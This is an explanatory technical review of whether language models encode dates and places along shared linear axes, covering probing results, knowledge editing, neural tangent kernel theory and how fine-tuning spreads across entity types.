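# Shared internal axes for time and place in language models, and whether they predict how edits and training generalize

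## What a shared axis is and what it might predict

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. While it runs, it holds a long list of numbers for each fragment, and researchers study these lists to find out what information the model has about the people, places and events in the text. Some of that information, such as year or latitude, has a natural order. A shared axis is a single line through the space of those numbers along which such a property increases for several kinds of thing. In a model with a shared axis for time, a medieval poet, a rock song and a newspaper headline all have positions on the same line, ordered by date.

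Developers keep changing models after the main training to correct facts, add skills and adjust what the models will and will not do. A change in one area can affect another where nobody thought to check. If very different things share an axis, developers might be able to use it to predict where to check.

### Activations, axes and readouts

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The list of numbers it holds for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the Llama-2 models that *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examines, the list has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. Each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two additions per layer. An attention module brings in information from other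 tokens, and a second block, the MLP, transforms what is already there and often supplies stored facts. For a name of several tokens, such as "Carl Sagan", researchers usually take the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole name.

An activation is a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space, so a list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in 4,096 dimensions. A direction, or axis, is a line in that space. The position of an activation *h* along an axis *u* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, written *u·h*. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as such directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, which covers all features of the input, from a weak one, which covers only some. For dates and coordinates, a direction must capture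 order as well as whether a concept is present. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, therefore define a monotonic representation, in which the value rises steadily as activations move along the direction.

A time axis is simple to build. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, take a few early texts and a few late ones, subtract the early group's embeddings from the late group's, and rank all other texts by how well they line up with the difference. These embeddings are lists of numbers returned by commercial embedding models, but the same arithmetic works on activations inside a model. Ideally the two groups differ only in date. If all the early texts are speeches and all the late ones are tweets, the axis will partly measure the difference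 between speeches and tweets.

The commoner tool is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations for thousands of names with known dates and fits the formula

*predicted year = w·h + b*

choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the squared errors are small. Because *w* has thousands of entries and could simply memorise the examples, the usual method also penalises large weights. The researcher then tries the probe on names that played no part in the fitting.

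The running example here comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's time data, which consist of death years of historical figures, release years of songs, films and books, and publication dates of headlines. People, songs and headlines are entity types, meaning kinds of thing that can have a date or a location. A shared time axis would place the activations for Dante (died 1321), "Bohemian Rhapsody" (1975), Carl Sagan (died 1996) and a 2020 headline about socially distanced pilgrims arriving in Mecca in that order, although almost everything else about them differs.

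A readout turns a position on an axis into an answer such as "1975". The readout can be either the later layers of the model itself or an outside probe. Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a representation forms from the claim that the model uses it to produce its output, and a probe can support only the first. A linear probe is also only a stand-in for the model's own readout, since, as *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out, most of the steps from one layer to the next are not linear.

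Two entity types can also share an axis but not a readout. People and songs might share the direction *w* but need different constants *b*, because all activations for people sit somewhat further along the line than those for songs of the same year. A readout fitted on people alone would then misdate every song by the same number of years. A claim that an axis is shared therefore needs some detail before anyone can test it. Lee and colleagues ask that any claim of linear representation name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. For a shared axis, the data must include the entity types that are supposed to share it.

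### Three arrangements that look alike from outside

Suppose a probe dates people, songs and headlines well. At least three internal arrangements would produce that success.

The model may really have one axis. If so, apart from a baseline for each type, the activation of anything with date *t* is *t·u* plus unrelated material, and the direction *u* is the same for Dante as for the headline.

Or each type may have its own axis, with people's dates along *u(people)* and songs' dates along *u(songs)*, at right angles to each other. A researcher who fits one probe on the mixed data will not notice, because the probe's weights can equal the sum *u(people) + u(songs)*. A person's activation has no component along the song axis, so the *u(songs)* term contributes zero and the *u(people)* term gives the right year. The reverse holds for songs. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility for the latitudes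 of cities and natural landmarks.

The remaining possibility is that the model has no axis, only many yes/no features such as "in France" or "in the 1960s". A probe can multiply the 1960s feature by 1965, the 1970s feature by 1975 and so on, then add up the results, which dates everything from the 1960s to 1965. In the spatial version, which Gurnee and Tegmark also describe, the probe puts each place at the centre of its country, so Paris and Marseille get the same latitude. The model then represents only which country a place is in, and the probe has learned the geometry from the labels. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example of the same problem. A model may have one direction for red and another for triangle, and a probe on their sum will seem to have found a feature for red triangles.

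A researcher can tell the arrangements apart by leaving the right data out of the probe's training set. Changing one of the directions through training should also have different effects in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Probe fitted on people, tried on songs | Probe fitted without the 1960s, tried on the 1960s | What a change to one direction should affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis for all types | Works, perhaps with a constant error | Works | All types, all periods |
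| A separate axis for each type | Fails | Works for types in the fitting data | One type, all periods |
| Yes/no features common to all types | Works | Fails | All types, one period |

So a probe that carries over from people to songs rules out separate axes for the two, but the model could still be using yes/no features. Withholding a decade from the probe's training data is a better test for those. It is not conclusive, because a model could have a hierarchy of yes/no features whose boundaries do not follow decades or countries, as Gurnee and Tegmark caution.

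Real models may fall between these cases. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture a mesh, in which a model places each item by combining the nearest of many reference points, at several scales. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a related layout for the number of characters in a line of text, where each feature responds to its own range of values. The directions of yes/no features can also lie in order. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen when words that often occur together get similar directions. In layouts like these, a change at 1965 should affect 1970 strongly and 1320 hardly at all. A model could also have something between one shared axis and several separate ones. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes number representations that lie in largely different subspaces for different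 tasks but keep the same internal structure. Two timelines of that sort would have the same shape, but a change to one might not affect the other.

### Sharing across entity types and across properties

A shared axis, in the sense used here, spans different types of entity, so that Karl Popper and "Bohemian Rhapsody" lie on one time axis. This is easy to confuse with sharing across the properties of one entity. Heinzerling and Inui use "numeric property" for something like birth year in general, and "numeric attribute" for one entity's value, such as Popper's 1902. A single person has several such attributes. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) look at people who have a birth year, a death year and a year in which their working life began, and ask how far a probe for one of these also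 picks up the others.

An axis shared by related dates calls for different evidence than one shared by unrelated dates. A person born in 1902 probably died in the twentieth century, so a probe for either birth or death year will partly predict the other even if the model stores them separately. Popper's dates have no such link to the release year of Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody". The desired effect of an edit also differs. If an editor changes Popper's birth year to 1950, the date of his first book should move too, but the song's release year should not.

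The running example mixes the two kinds slightly, since it uses death years for people, release years for songs and publication dates for headlines. These share a looser property, something like "when this belongs". A single position on an axis cannot encode both Popper's birth in 1902 and his death in 1994. An axis shared by all three types may therefore encode a person's rough era, while other parts of the activation encode the exact birth and death years. In that case, the axis would predict shifts of era better than changes in particular dates.

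### Three forecasts

If different kinds of entity share a time axis, changing the dates of one kind should affect the others predictably. This gives three forecasts, one for each common way that developers change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and that stay fixed while it runs. Steering, which *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats as an alternative to changing the weights, moves activations along a direction. It can show that a readout responds to an axis, but not what training would do to that axis. A correct forecast supports a shared axis only if a simpler predictor would have missed it, since two facts can change together just because their subjects or wording are similar.

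Knowledge editing is a small, targeted change to the weights that is meant to replace one stored fact. Say an editor moves Sagan's death from 1996 to 1946. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) judges edits partly by reliability, meaning that the model gives the new answer, and by locality, meaning that answers to unrelated questions stay as they were. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, write the outcome as

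*F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF)*

where *F* stands for the old facts, *ΔF* for the intended edit and *R(ΔF)* for its ripple effects, the changes in other facts. They separate ripples to facts about the same entity from ripples to seemingly unrelated facts whose activations lie close by. The shared-axis forecast belongs with the latter: songs and headlines should drift, and they should drift earlier. To be right it would have to pick out dated facts over undated ones, get the sign of the drift, and say whether everything on the axis moves or only what lies near 1996. It would also need the edit to have altered the axis or its readout, since an edit that merely gives Sagan a new position on an unchanged axis provides no reason for any song to move. Editors care because they cannot recheck every fact in a model after every correction. A forecast that worked would give them a short list of facts to protect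 beforehand and test afterwards.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, and it can change all of the weights. If a model uses the same time axis for songs, people and headlines, then fine-tuning it only on true statements about songs of the 1950s should also shift its dates for people and headlines towards the past, even though neither appears in the data. Testing this requires a comparison model fine-tuned on the same number of songs from all decades, because any narrow training might make dates worse in general. The shift also has to appear in the dates themselves. A model that begins to write like a journalist of 1955 has generalized from its data, but perhaps by adopting a style of writing rather than through a time axis. The prediction matters in practice because fine-tuning data are nearly always narrow, and people who tune a model on one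 archive or one country's records would like to know what happens to its answers about the rest of the world.

Value training is fine-tuning meant to change what a model favours, refuses or aims at. For example, it might reward a model for recommending older songs over newer ones. If the preference attaches to the time axis, the model should come to favour older films and older thinkers too. This is the most demanding forecast, because the axis must affect choices as well as answers about dates. The same result could also arise if the model learned a general rule to prefer old things. The axis account would gain some support if the preference grew with the gap in years, and if it held for items whose age the prompt never mentions. Most values that developers care about, such as honesty or caution, have no equivalent of dates to check positions against, so it is harder even to establish that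 two domains share an axis. Yet the stakes are highest in value training, because developers can train on only a limited range of situations and count on the result to spread to the others, and a flaw could spread in the same way. Barez and colleagues describe the converse worry, that later fine-tuning on an unrelated task may bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

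## Theory: how a weight change on one entity reaches others

All three forecasts assume that a change made for one entity spreads to others through the axis they share. We can use calculus to check this assumption before running any experiment. For a small change in the weights, a short formula gives the resulting change in every other answer, which depends as much on where the changed weights are in the model as on the shared axis.

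### The first-order rule

Let *f(x)* be the model's output for an input *x*. For simplicity, assume the output is a single number, such as the year the model gives for Carl Sagan's death. The gradient *∇f(x)* is a list with one entry for each weight in the model, giving the rate at which *f(x)* changes as that weight increases.

Training on *x* needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. If the target is *y*, a common choice is half the squared error, ½(*f(x)* − *y*)². One step of gradient descent then changes the weights by

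*Δθ = −η · (f(x) − y) · ∇f(x)*

where *θ* stands for all the weights together and *η*, the step size, is a small positive number that the developer chooses. When the output is too low, the error *f(x) − y* is negative, the two minus signs cancel, and the step raises the output.

Now take a second input *x′* that plays no part in the step, say a question about the release year of "Bohemian Rhapsody". The model answers it with the same weights, so the answer may change anyway. For a small step, the change is roughly the inner product (the same sum of products that gives a position on an axis) of the gradient for *x′* with the change in the weights. Substituting the step gives the first-order rule:

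*Δf(x′) ≈ −η · (f(x) − y) · K(x′, x)*, where *K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′)·∇f(x)*

The step size and the error are the same for every *x′*, so *K*, the inner product of the two gradients, determines which other answers move, in which direction, and how far relative to each other. Researchers call *K* the neural tangent kernel because the rule replaces the model with its linear approximation at the current weights.

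Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives a version of the rule for models that output probabilities. It has the same form, but replaces the error with the gap between the predicted and target probabilities and adds a factor that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The rule omits terms of the order of the step size squared. Ren illustrates it with handwritten digits: a training step on a picture of a 4 also makes the model more likely to answer "4" for a picture of a 9, but hardly changes its answer for a picture of a 0. Language models often write an answer as several tokens, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that the formula applies directly only to the first. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, follow how the influence builds up over whole responses.

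Dividing *K* by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine, or gradient similarity. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it correlates with ripple effects (*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*). But the cosine leaves out the gradients' lengths, so an answer with a short gradient will hardly move even if the cosine is high.

The kernel is also symmetric, which *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states as a theorem about single steps. If a ten-year error on Sagan moves the song by one year, a ten-year error on the song should move Sagan by one year. If experiments find a larger effect in one direction, something else must differ, such as the size of the errors or the number of steps.

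### Changing the readout

A toy model with three numbers per activation shows what a shared axis contributes. The numbers stand for time, person and song. A late person has the activation (0.5, 1, 0) and an early person (−0.5, 1, 0), while a late song has (0.5, 0, 1) and an early song (−0.5, 0, 1). People and songs share the time axis, and the other two entries give each type its own baseline. The output is *w·h*, where *h* is the activation and *w* is a list of three readout weights. The weight on time is 100, so the outputs for late and early entities of the same type differ by 100 years.

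Suppose training can change only the readout *w*. The gradient of *w·h* with respect to *w* is *h*, so *K* is the inner product of the two activations. One training step on the late person, with a target 10 years above the current output and a step size of 0.1, moves the readout by 0.1 × 10 × (0.5, 1, 0) = (0.5, 1, 0). The first column of results below gives the resulting change in each output, in years. The other columns give the changes for models in which people and songs have separate time axes.

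| Entity | One shared time axis | Separate time axes | Separate time axes, plus an entry of 1 in every activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late person (trained) | +1.25 | +1.25 | +2.25 |
| Early person | +0.75 | +0.75 | +1.75 |
| Late song | +0.25 | 0 | +1 |
| Early song | −0.25 | 0 | +1 |

With a shared axis, the late song moves later and the early song moves earlier. Only the extra 0.5 on the time weight reaches songs, and it widens the gap between the late and early songs by half a year. The rest of the correction goes into the baseline for people, so the step spreads out the dates for other types without moving them all earlier or later.

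This counts against the simplest form of the forecasts. If an editor moved Sagan's death earlier by retraining such a readout, the outputs for late songs would move earlier, but those for early songs would move later. Training on early songs whose outputs are too high would stretch the axis and move the outputs for late people even later.

A correction confined to people from one period spreads to songs, but one that applies equally to early and late people does not. Suppose both the late and the early person need to move 10 years later. Their time entries cancel, so the readout moves by (0, 2, 0) and the songs' dates don't change. Further steps move everyone's date the full 10 years, still without redating the songs, even though people and songs share an axis.

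The shared axis makes a difference here, because the songs do not move when the axes are separate (third column). But in the last column, every activation also has an entry equal to 1, as a model might have for "this is a name", and both songs rise by a year without a common time axis. Activations in real models may well have such common parts, so an experimenter who finds that songs moved would need to check whether late and early songs moved differently.

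### Changing a lookup

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat part of an MLP block as a lookup table for facts: a weight matrix *W* turns a key *k*, computed from the name, into a value *Wk*, which the block adds to the activation. Their editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one change to the matrix, meaning a change that acts along a single key direction. In its simplest form, the new matrix is

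*W′ = W + δkᵀ / (k·k)*

where *δ* is the wanted value minus the present one. The edited name now gets exactly the wanted value. For any other name, with key *k′*, the value changes by

*(k·k′) / (k·k) × δ*

If the keys have equal length, the fraction in front is the cosine between them, so a name whose key has cosine 0.1 with Sagan's receives 10% of the edit. Suppose the edit moves Sagan's death 50 years earlier and one readout serves all types. The date for that name then moves 5 years earlier, whether the name belongs to a person or a song and whether the date is 1321 or 1975. The date for a name with cosine −0.1 moves 5 years later, and the date for a name whose key is at right angles to Sagan's does not move, even if that name lies next to Sagan on the time axis.

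The shared axis still affects how the leaked 10% changes the answer. If the readout for songs does not depend on the direction *δ*, the song's activation changes but the date the model gives for it does not. The axis can therefore help predict what kind of error will occur, but not which names it will affect.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the same fraction for the editing methods used in practice, which compare keys after whitening them. Whitening rescales the space so that keys vary equally in all directions, which can make two keys more or less alike. Across six model families, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1, most pairs of keys were nearly at right angles, but the distribution had heavy tails, with a few pairs much more alike. Keys were closer to right angles in larger models. This suggests that a single edit would noticeably disturb a few names and barely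 affect most of the timeline.

But leaks add up over repeated edits. If a hundred edits each move a date 50 years earlier, and each passes on 1% of that shift to the same song, the song's date ends up 50 years too early.

### Adding a constant offset

Some layers also add a bias, a fixed list of numbers that is the same for every input. Suppose training changes the bias by −0.1 along the time axis of the toy model. With a time weight of 100, every person and every song moves 10 years earlier, which is the uniform drift described in the forecasts.

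Gradient descent can produce a uniform drift. If the output is *w·(h + b)*, where *b* is the bias, the gradient of the output with respect to *b* is *w* for every entity, so all pairs have the same *K* and all outputs move together. The outputs would also move together in a model with separate time axes for people and songs, provided both types used the same readout. If people and songs shared the axis but had different readouts, with a time weight of 100 for people and 50 for songs, the same offset of −0.1 would move people by 10 years and songs by 5. A uniform drift is therefore evidence about the readout at least as much as about the axis.

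### Why the location of the change matters

One formula covers these cases. Take any weight matrix in the model, and let *k(x)* be the list of numbers that enters it at a given token. Let *r(x)* be the direction in which a small push on the numbers leaving the matrix would raise the final answer fastest. For a single token, the matrix contributes

*(r(x)·r(x′)) × (k(x)·k(x′))*

to the kernel. The total is the sum of such terms over all the weights in training. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, write the kernel as a sum over layers in this way and use it to choose which layers to fine-tune.

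A time axis that people and songs share after the matrix tends to make *r(x)* and *r(x′)* alike, and one they share before the matrix makes *k(x)* and *k(x′)* somewhat alike. The change spreads only if both factors are nonzero.

A shared axis is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a change to spread from one entity to another. Sagan and a song may have exactly the same *r*, but if their keys are at right angles, an edit to that matrix cannot pass from one to the other. A change can also spread without a shared axis, since two questions can have similar keys because their wording is similar or because all activations share a component. Forecasting the spread of a change from a shared axis requires specifying which weights will change, because the same axis in the same model gives different forecasts for an edit to one MLP matrix and for fine-tuning of the final layers.

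### Shared in use, separate in training

A model can use one axis for everything and still not update everything together. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) describes this as a difference between the forward pass, which runs from the input to the answer, and the backward pass, which runs from the error back to the weights and produces the gradients. Structure that several tasks share in the forward pass does not necessarily guide the corrections in the backward pass.

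Gradient descent changes every trainable weight that affects the answer, in proportion to its effect. Some of these weights read the shared axis, while others are used for only one entity.

Consider a song and a person with the same date. A lookup puts each of them at position *b* on a shared axis, and a readout multiplies the position by *v*, so both outputs are *b × v*. Now train on the song alone and let both the readout and the song's position change. The person's position stays put, so the person can move only through *v*. By the first-order rule, the person's output moves by this fraction of the song's movement:

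*b² / (b² + v²)*

If *b* and *v* are both 1, the fraction is one half. If *b* is 10 and *v* is 0.1, it is 99.99%, and if *b* is 0.1 and *v* is 10, it is 0.01%. All three models start with the same outputs and place the song and the person at the same point on the same axis. A linear probe would do equally well on each, because its weights adjust to the scale, even though the correction spreads almost completely in one model and hardly at all in another.

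Park suspects something similar in small models trained on a map of cities. Some kinds of fine-tuning seem to place new cities outside the shared map, but the evidence is correlational.

### How far the rule holds

The rule is exact for the toy readout because the output is a weighted sum of fixed numbers. It is only approximate when two trainable quantities multiply each other. In the model with *b* and *v*, suppose both start at 1 and the target for the song is 2. By the rule, a single step of size 0.5 should bring the output for the song to exactly 2. The step actually raises both *b* and *v* to 1.5, so the output is 2.25.

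Many small steps avoid the overshoot, but the gradients change along the way. The song's position and the readout both grow to about 1.41, and their product is 2. The person ends at 1.41, not the 1.5 predicted from the initial gradients.

Real networks also contain units that stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. Such a unit has no gradient while it is off, so the rule misses any effect it has once a larger step switches it on. The output has a threshold too, because a model prints a different year only when another token becomes more probable than the current top one. A small leak may therefore change the probabilities without changing any printed date.

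In very wide networks trained with small step sizes, the kernel hardly changes during training, so one measurement at the start would be enough. Ren relies on a weaker condition, that the ranking of influences stays about the same. In the digit experiment, the ranking held for most of the training after a messy first 30 passes through the data, even though the sizes of the influences changed a good deal. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied 14 language tasks and extended the theory to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. When they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, fine-tuning often behaved as a fixed kernel predicts.

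Rahimi Afzal and colleagues keep fine-tuning close to the straight-line approximation by penalising distance from the original weights. They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights. When the task was to judge whether sentences were grammatical, the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its approximation fell from 1.47 without a penalty to 1.12 with a moderate one, with almost no loss of accuracy. The strongest penalty reduced the gap to 1.06 but lowered accuracy by five percentage points. On film reviews the effect was less consistent, and weak penalties gave a larger gap than no penalty. These gaps were measured on the task used for training, so we cannot infer from them how well the approximation predicts changes in unrelated facts.

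### When fine-tuning distorts the axis

In the last example, the song and the person both started at 1 on the axis. Training moved the song to 1.41 but did not move the person, so they no longer share a position even though they have the same date. Fine-tuning has damaged the shared encoding of dates that the forecast relied on.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) gave an early statement of this problem in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analyse a network with two linear layers. The first turns inputs into features, which correspond to activations here, and the second, the head, turns features into an answer. Gradient descent changes the features only for inputs that have some component along the training data. Inputs at right angles to all of the training data keep their old features, but the head adapts to the new features and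 so fits the old ones badly.

Their theorem sets a lower limit on the resulting error for unfamiliar inputs. The limit holds at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid it. It grows with the distance between the head's starting values and the best ones, which is usually large because developers start a new head at random or at zero. If the pretrained features are good, freezing them and training only the head is safer.

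Tests on image classifiers showed the same pattern. Full fine-tuning reached 85.1% accuracy on familiar kinds of images and 59.3% on unfamiliar ones, while training only the head reached 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network did best on both, with 85.7% and 68.9%.

The measured changes in the features fit the theory less closely. On one dataset of animal pictures, features moved by 0.0188 on average for familiar kinds and by 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but the features of unfamiliar images still moved almost as much. The theorem is also harder to apply to language models, because developers usually keep the output layer from pretraining when they fine-tune on text. The badly placed head that the theorem relies on is therefore often absent. Distortion can still occur, as in the examples of the song and the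 person, but the theorem can't be used to predict its size.

Later work has qualified both the diagnosis and the remedy. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) notes that a new head with small starting weights can take up most of the adaptation while the features change little, although full fine-tuning may also rotate the features into a different subspace. An axis measured before such a rotation could point the wrong way afterwards. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) finds that training the head first does not always protect the features. Even with unlimited data, this first stage may not find the right output weights for the features, and in the paper's experiments the distortion was then about as bad as under full fine-tuning. The paper studies a compromise in which the inner layers learn more slowly than the outer ones, which lets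 the network learn new features, unlike training only the head.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) work out when a network reuses its old features and when it learns new ones, for diagonal linear networks, in which each feature has its own path from input to output. Depending on the starting weights, fine-tuning may reuse pretrained features almost unchanged, pick out a few features regardless of pretraining, ignore pretraining without favouring a few features, or partly reuse pretrained features and partly refine them. They prove that no setting gives both the fullest reuse and the strongest preference for a few features.

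The size of the early weights relative to the late ones at the start of pretraining matters most. In these networks, that ratio changes the hidden features, and through them the outcome of fine-tuning, without affecting which solution pretraining favours. The models with different *b* and *v* behave similarly. In an image network pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two others, smaller early weights improved the results, as the theory predicts, although the order of the settings was not always consistent. The theory gives every feature its own path, so it cannot describe people and songs feeding into one axis. It does suggest measuring the scale of the weights on either side of an axis, which a probe's accuracy does not measure.

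## Probing evidence: can one readout serve several entity types?

The calculations above assume a shared axis, so they aren't evidence that real models have one. That claim comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who fitted linear probes to the activations for almost 187,000 places, people, titles and headlines. They also ran a limited version of the most direct test, which is to fit a probe on some entity types and try it on another.

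### Six datasets

Three of the datasets are about place. One covers cities, natural landmarks and buildings around the world. Another covers the United States and also includes counties, zip codes and colleges. The third covers New York City, including its schools, churches, transport and public housing. The other three datasets are about time. One contains people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, another contains songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the third contains *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

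Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they fitted a linear probe using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They scored the probes on new names by R², the share of the variation in the true dates or coordinates that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. Probes on the largest model scored between 0.75 and 0.91 on five of the datasets, but only 0.36 on New York City, where most of the places are obscure.

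The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A small neural network probe scored barely higher than a linear one, so the information is close to linear. Asking for the date or location before giving the name also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. The models seem to compute an approximate date or location as they process a name, whether or not they are prompted for it.

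### Holding out an entity type

Gurnee and Tegmark removed every example of one entity type, such as books, from the fitting data and then tested the probe on that type, to rule out a probe that merely adds up separate axes for each type.

The metric was proximity error. Carl Sagan died in 1996, so if a probe predicts 1970, its proximity error is the share of all entities whose predicted dates fall closer to 1996 than 1970 does. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and lower is better. The metric accounts for how densely entities are clustered, so a 500 km error matters more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

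The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how much of the probe's advantage over chance (0.5 minus the error) remains when an entity type is left out of the fitting data.

| Dataset | R² | Error, type included | Error, type held out | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.113 | 0.147 | 91% |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.173 | 0.203 | 91% |
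| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.266 | 0.322 | 76% |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 100% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.159 | 0.271 | 67% |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.144 | 0.219 | 79% |

The held-out errors are all well below 0.5, which is close to what they would be if the types had separate axes at right angles. The types within each dataset therefore share at least part of an axis.

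Accuracy drops most for songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the probe still puts the held-out titles in roughly the right order, and they suspect that it gets the offset wrong. If so, the types share an axis but each needs its own constant. The types are unevenly spread over the decades, so a probe can infer part of an entity's date from its type, and that part goes wrong for a type missing from its training data. This explanation fits another of their results, that the first few directions along which activations vary most mainly separate the entity types. One could test it by estimating a constant for books from a few dated titles and checking whether most of the error disappears.

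The test doesn't show that people, songs and headlines share one time axis, because each probe was fitted and tested within one dataset. No probe fitted on people was tested on songs, for example. The types in the dataset of historical figures are presumably occupations, and it is not very surprising that a probe fitted on other people can predict dates for poets. The datasets for people and songs also overlap only from 1950 to 2000, and those for people and headlines have no years in common.

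Gurnee and Tegmark also held out only types that made up less than half of a dataset. They never held out songs or populated places, so we do not know whether a probe fitted on books and films could date songs. The titles include the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It", so a probe could date a book partly from its author.

Some evidence spans several datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons (single units inside an MLP block) whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some whose activity tracks time or place for all the entity types in their data, and fixing one of the time neurons at different values changes the decade the model predicts. Nobody trained these neurons to predict dates, so their response to several entity types cannot be the result of a probe adding up separate axes. But a neuron that responds to both people and songs may be only a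 small part of how the model represents either.

### Holding out a country or a century

A probe could also pass the entity-type test by relying on yes/no features that cities and landmarks share, so Gurnee and Tegmark ran a second test that held out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out a century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. For songs, films and books, leaving out a decade raised it from 0.105 to 0.122. The error rose more for places, from 0.071 to 0.164 when a country was left out and from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance, when a New York borough was left out.

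In the maps of held-out countries, the probe tended to put each country in the right direction from the centre but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout, and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. If they are right, a forecast based on the axis should be more accurate about the direction in which other places move than about the distance.

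Probes do much worse when the gap in the fitting data is larger. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, held out whole continents and long historical periods, using the same places and people. For a missing continent, the probe on Llama-2-7B did worse than guessing the average location, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were missing, half of its longitudes for American places were off by more than 150 degrees. With one of five periods missing, R² for the year of death was 0.19, compared with 0.78 when the fitting data covered every period. The median error was 97 to 133 years for the three middle periods, but 509 years for the earliest and 337 for the latest. In Gurnee and Tegmark's test, nearly every missing century had neighbours on both sides, which may be why predicting dates in a missing century looked so easy.

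Barenholtz also found that the axis for people is coarse. The probe usually got the era about right, with a median error of 95 years, but within a century its dates had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true ones. A new probe did no better after Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that could be predicted from the century. On an axis this coarse, changing Sagan's death from 1996 to 1946 is barely a movement. The axis for songs, films and books must be finer, because the same model reached an R² of 0.79 on them even though those data span only 70 years. The model may have learned release years better than death years, but the difference is still a reason to doubt that one scale with the same precision serves both.

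### Decoders shared by several relations

A readout can also return a word instead of a number. Hernandez and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a single linear formula often recovers a whole relation, such as the country that a city is in:

*o = W·s + b*

Here *s* is the activation for the subject, such as "Paris", *W* is a matrix and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. The model's output layer then turns *o* into a word, which should be "France". In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a decoder fitted for one relation also works for others. They applied each decoder to the subjects of every relation and recorded how often the top word was correct. With 79 relations, chosen so that many overlapped, this gave a table of 6,241 scores.

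The high scores formed blocks. Decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic scored about 0.65 on each other's subjects. The occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the decoder made for them. Decoders for the inside and outside colours of fruit scored only about 0.3, but they did about as well when swapped. Between blocks with no property in common, the scores were zero. Christ and colleagues conclude that a decoder extracts a coarse property of the subject, such as its country, rather than a specific relation. Such a decoder does not distinguish the country of a capital city from the country of a food. The blocks also appeared in two other models.

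Christ and colleagues grouped eight relations whose answer is a year, including births, deaths, coronations, coups, and the beginnings and ends of wars. They assumed that these relations share a property, and the cross-evaluation supported this. A year decoder that works for both people and wars is more direct evidence for a common time axis than anything in the held-out-type test. But each relation has only 19 to 30 examples. The scoring also uses only a single token, so in a model that splits years into several tokens, a decoder could succeed by getting only the decade or century right.

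Decoders can also carry over for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. The decoder for the first letter of a word worked on superlatives, because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. In another block of relations, such as theorems named after mathematicians, the subject already contains the answer, so copying is enough. Decoders did not carry over between the relations that Christ and colleagues had grouped under "age".

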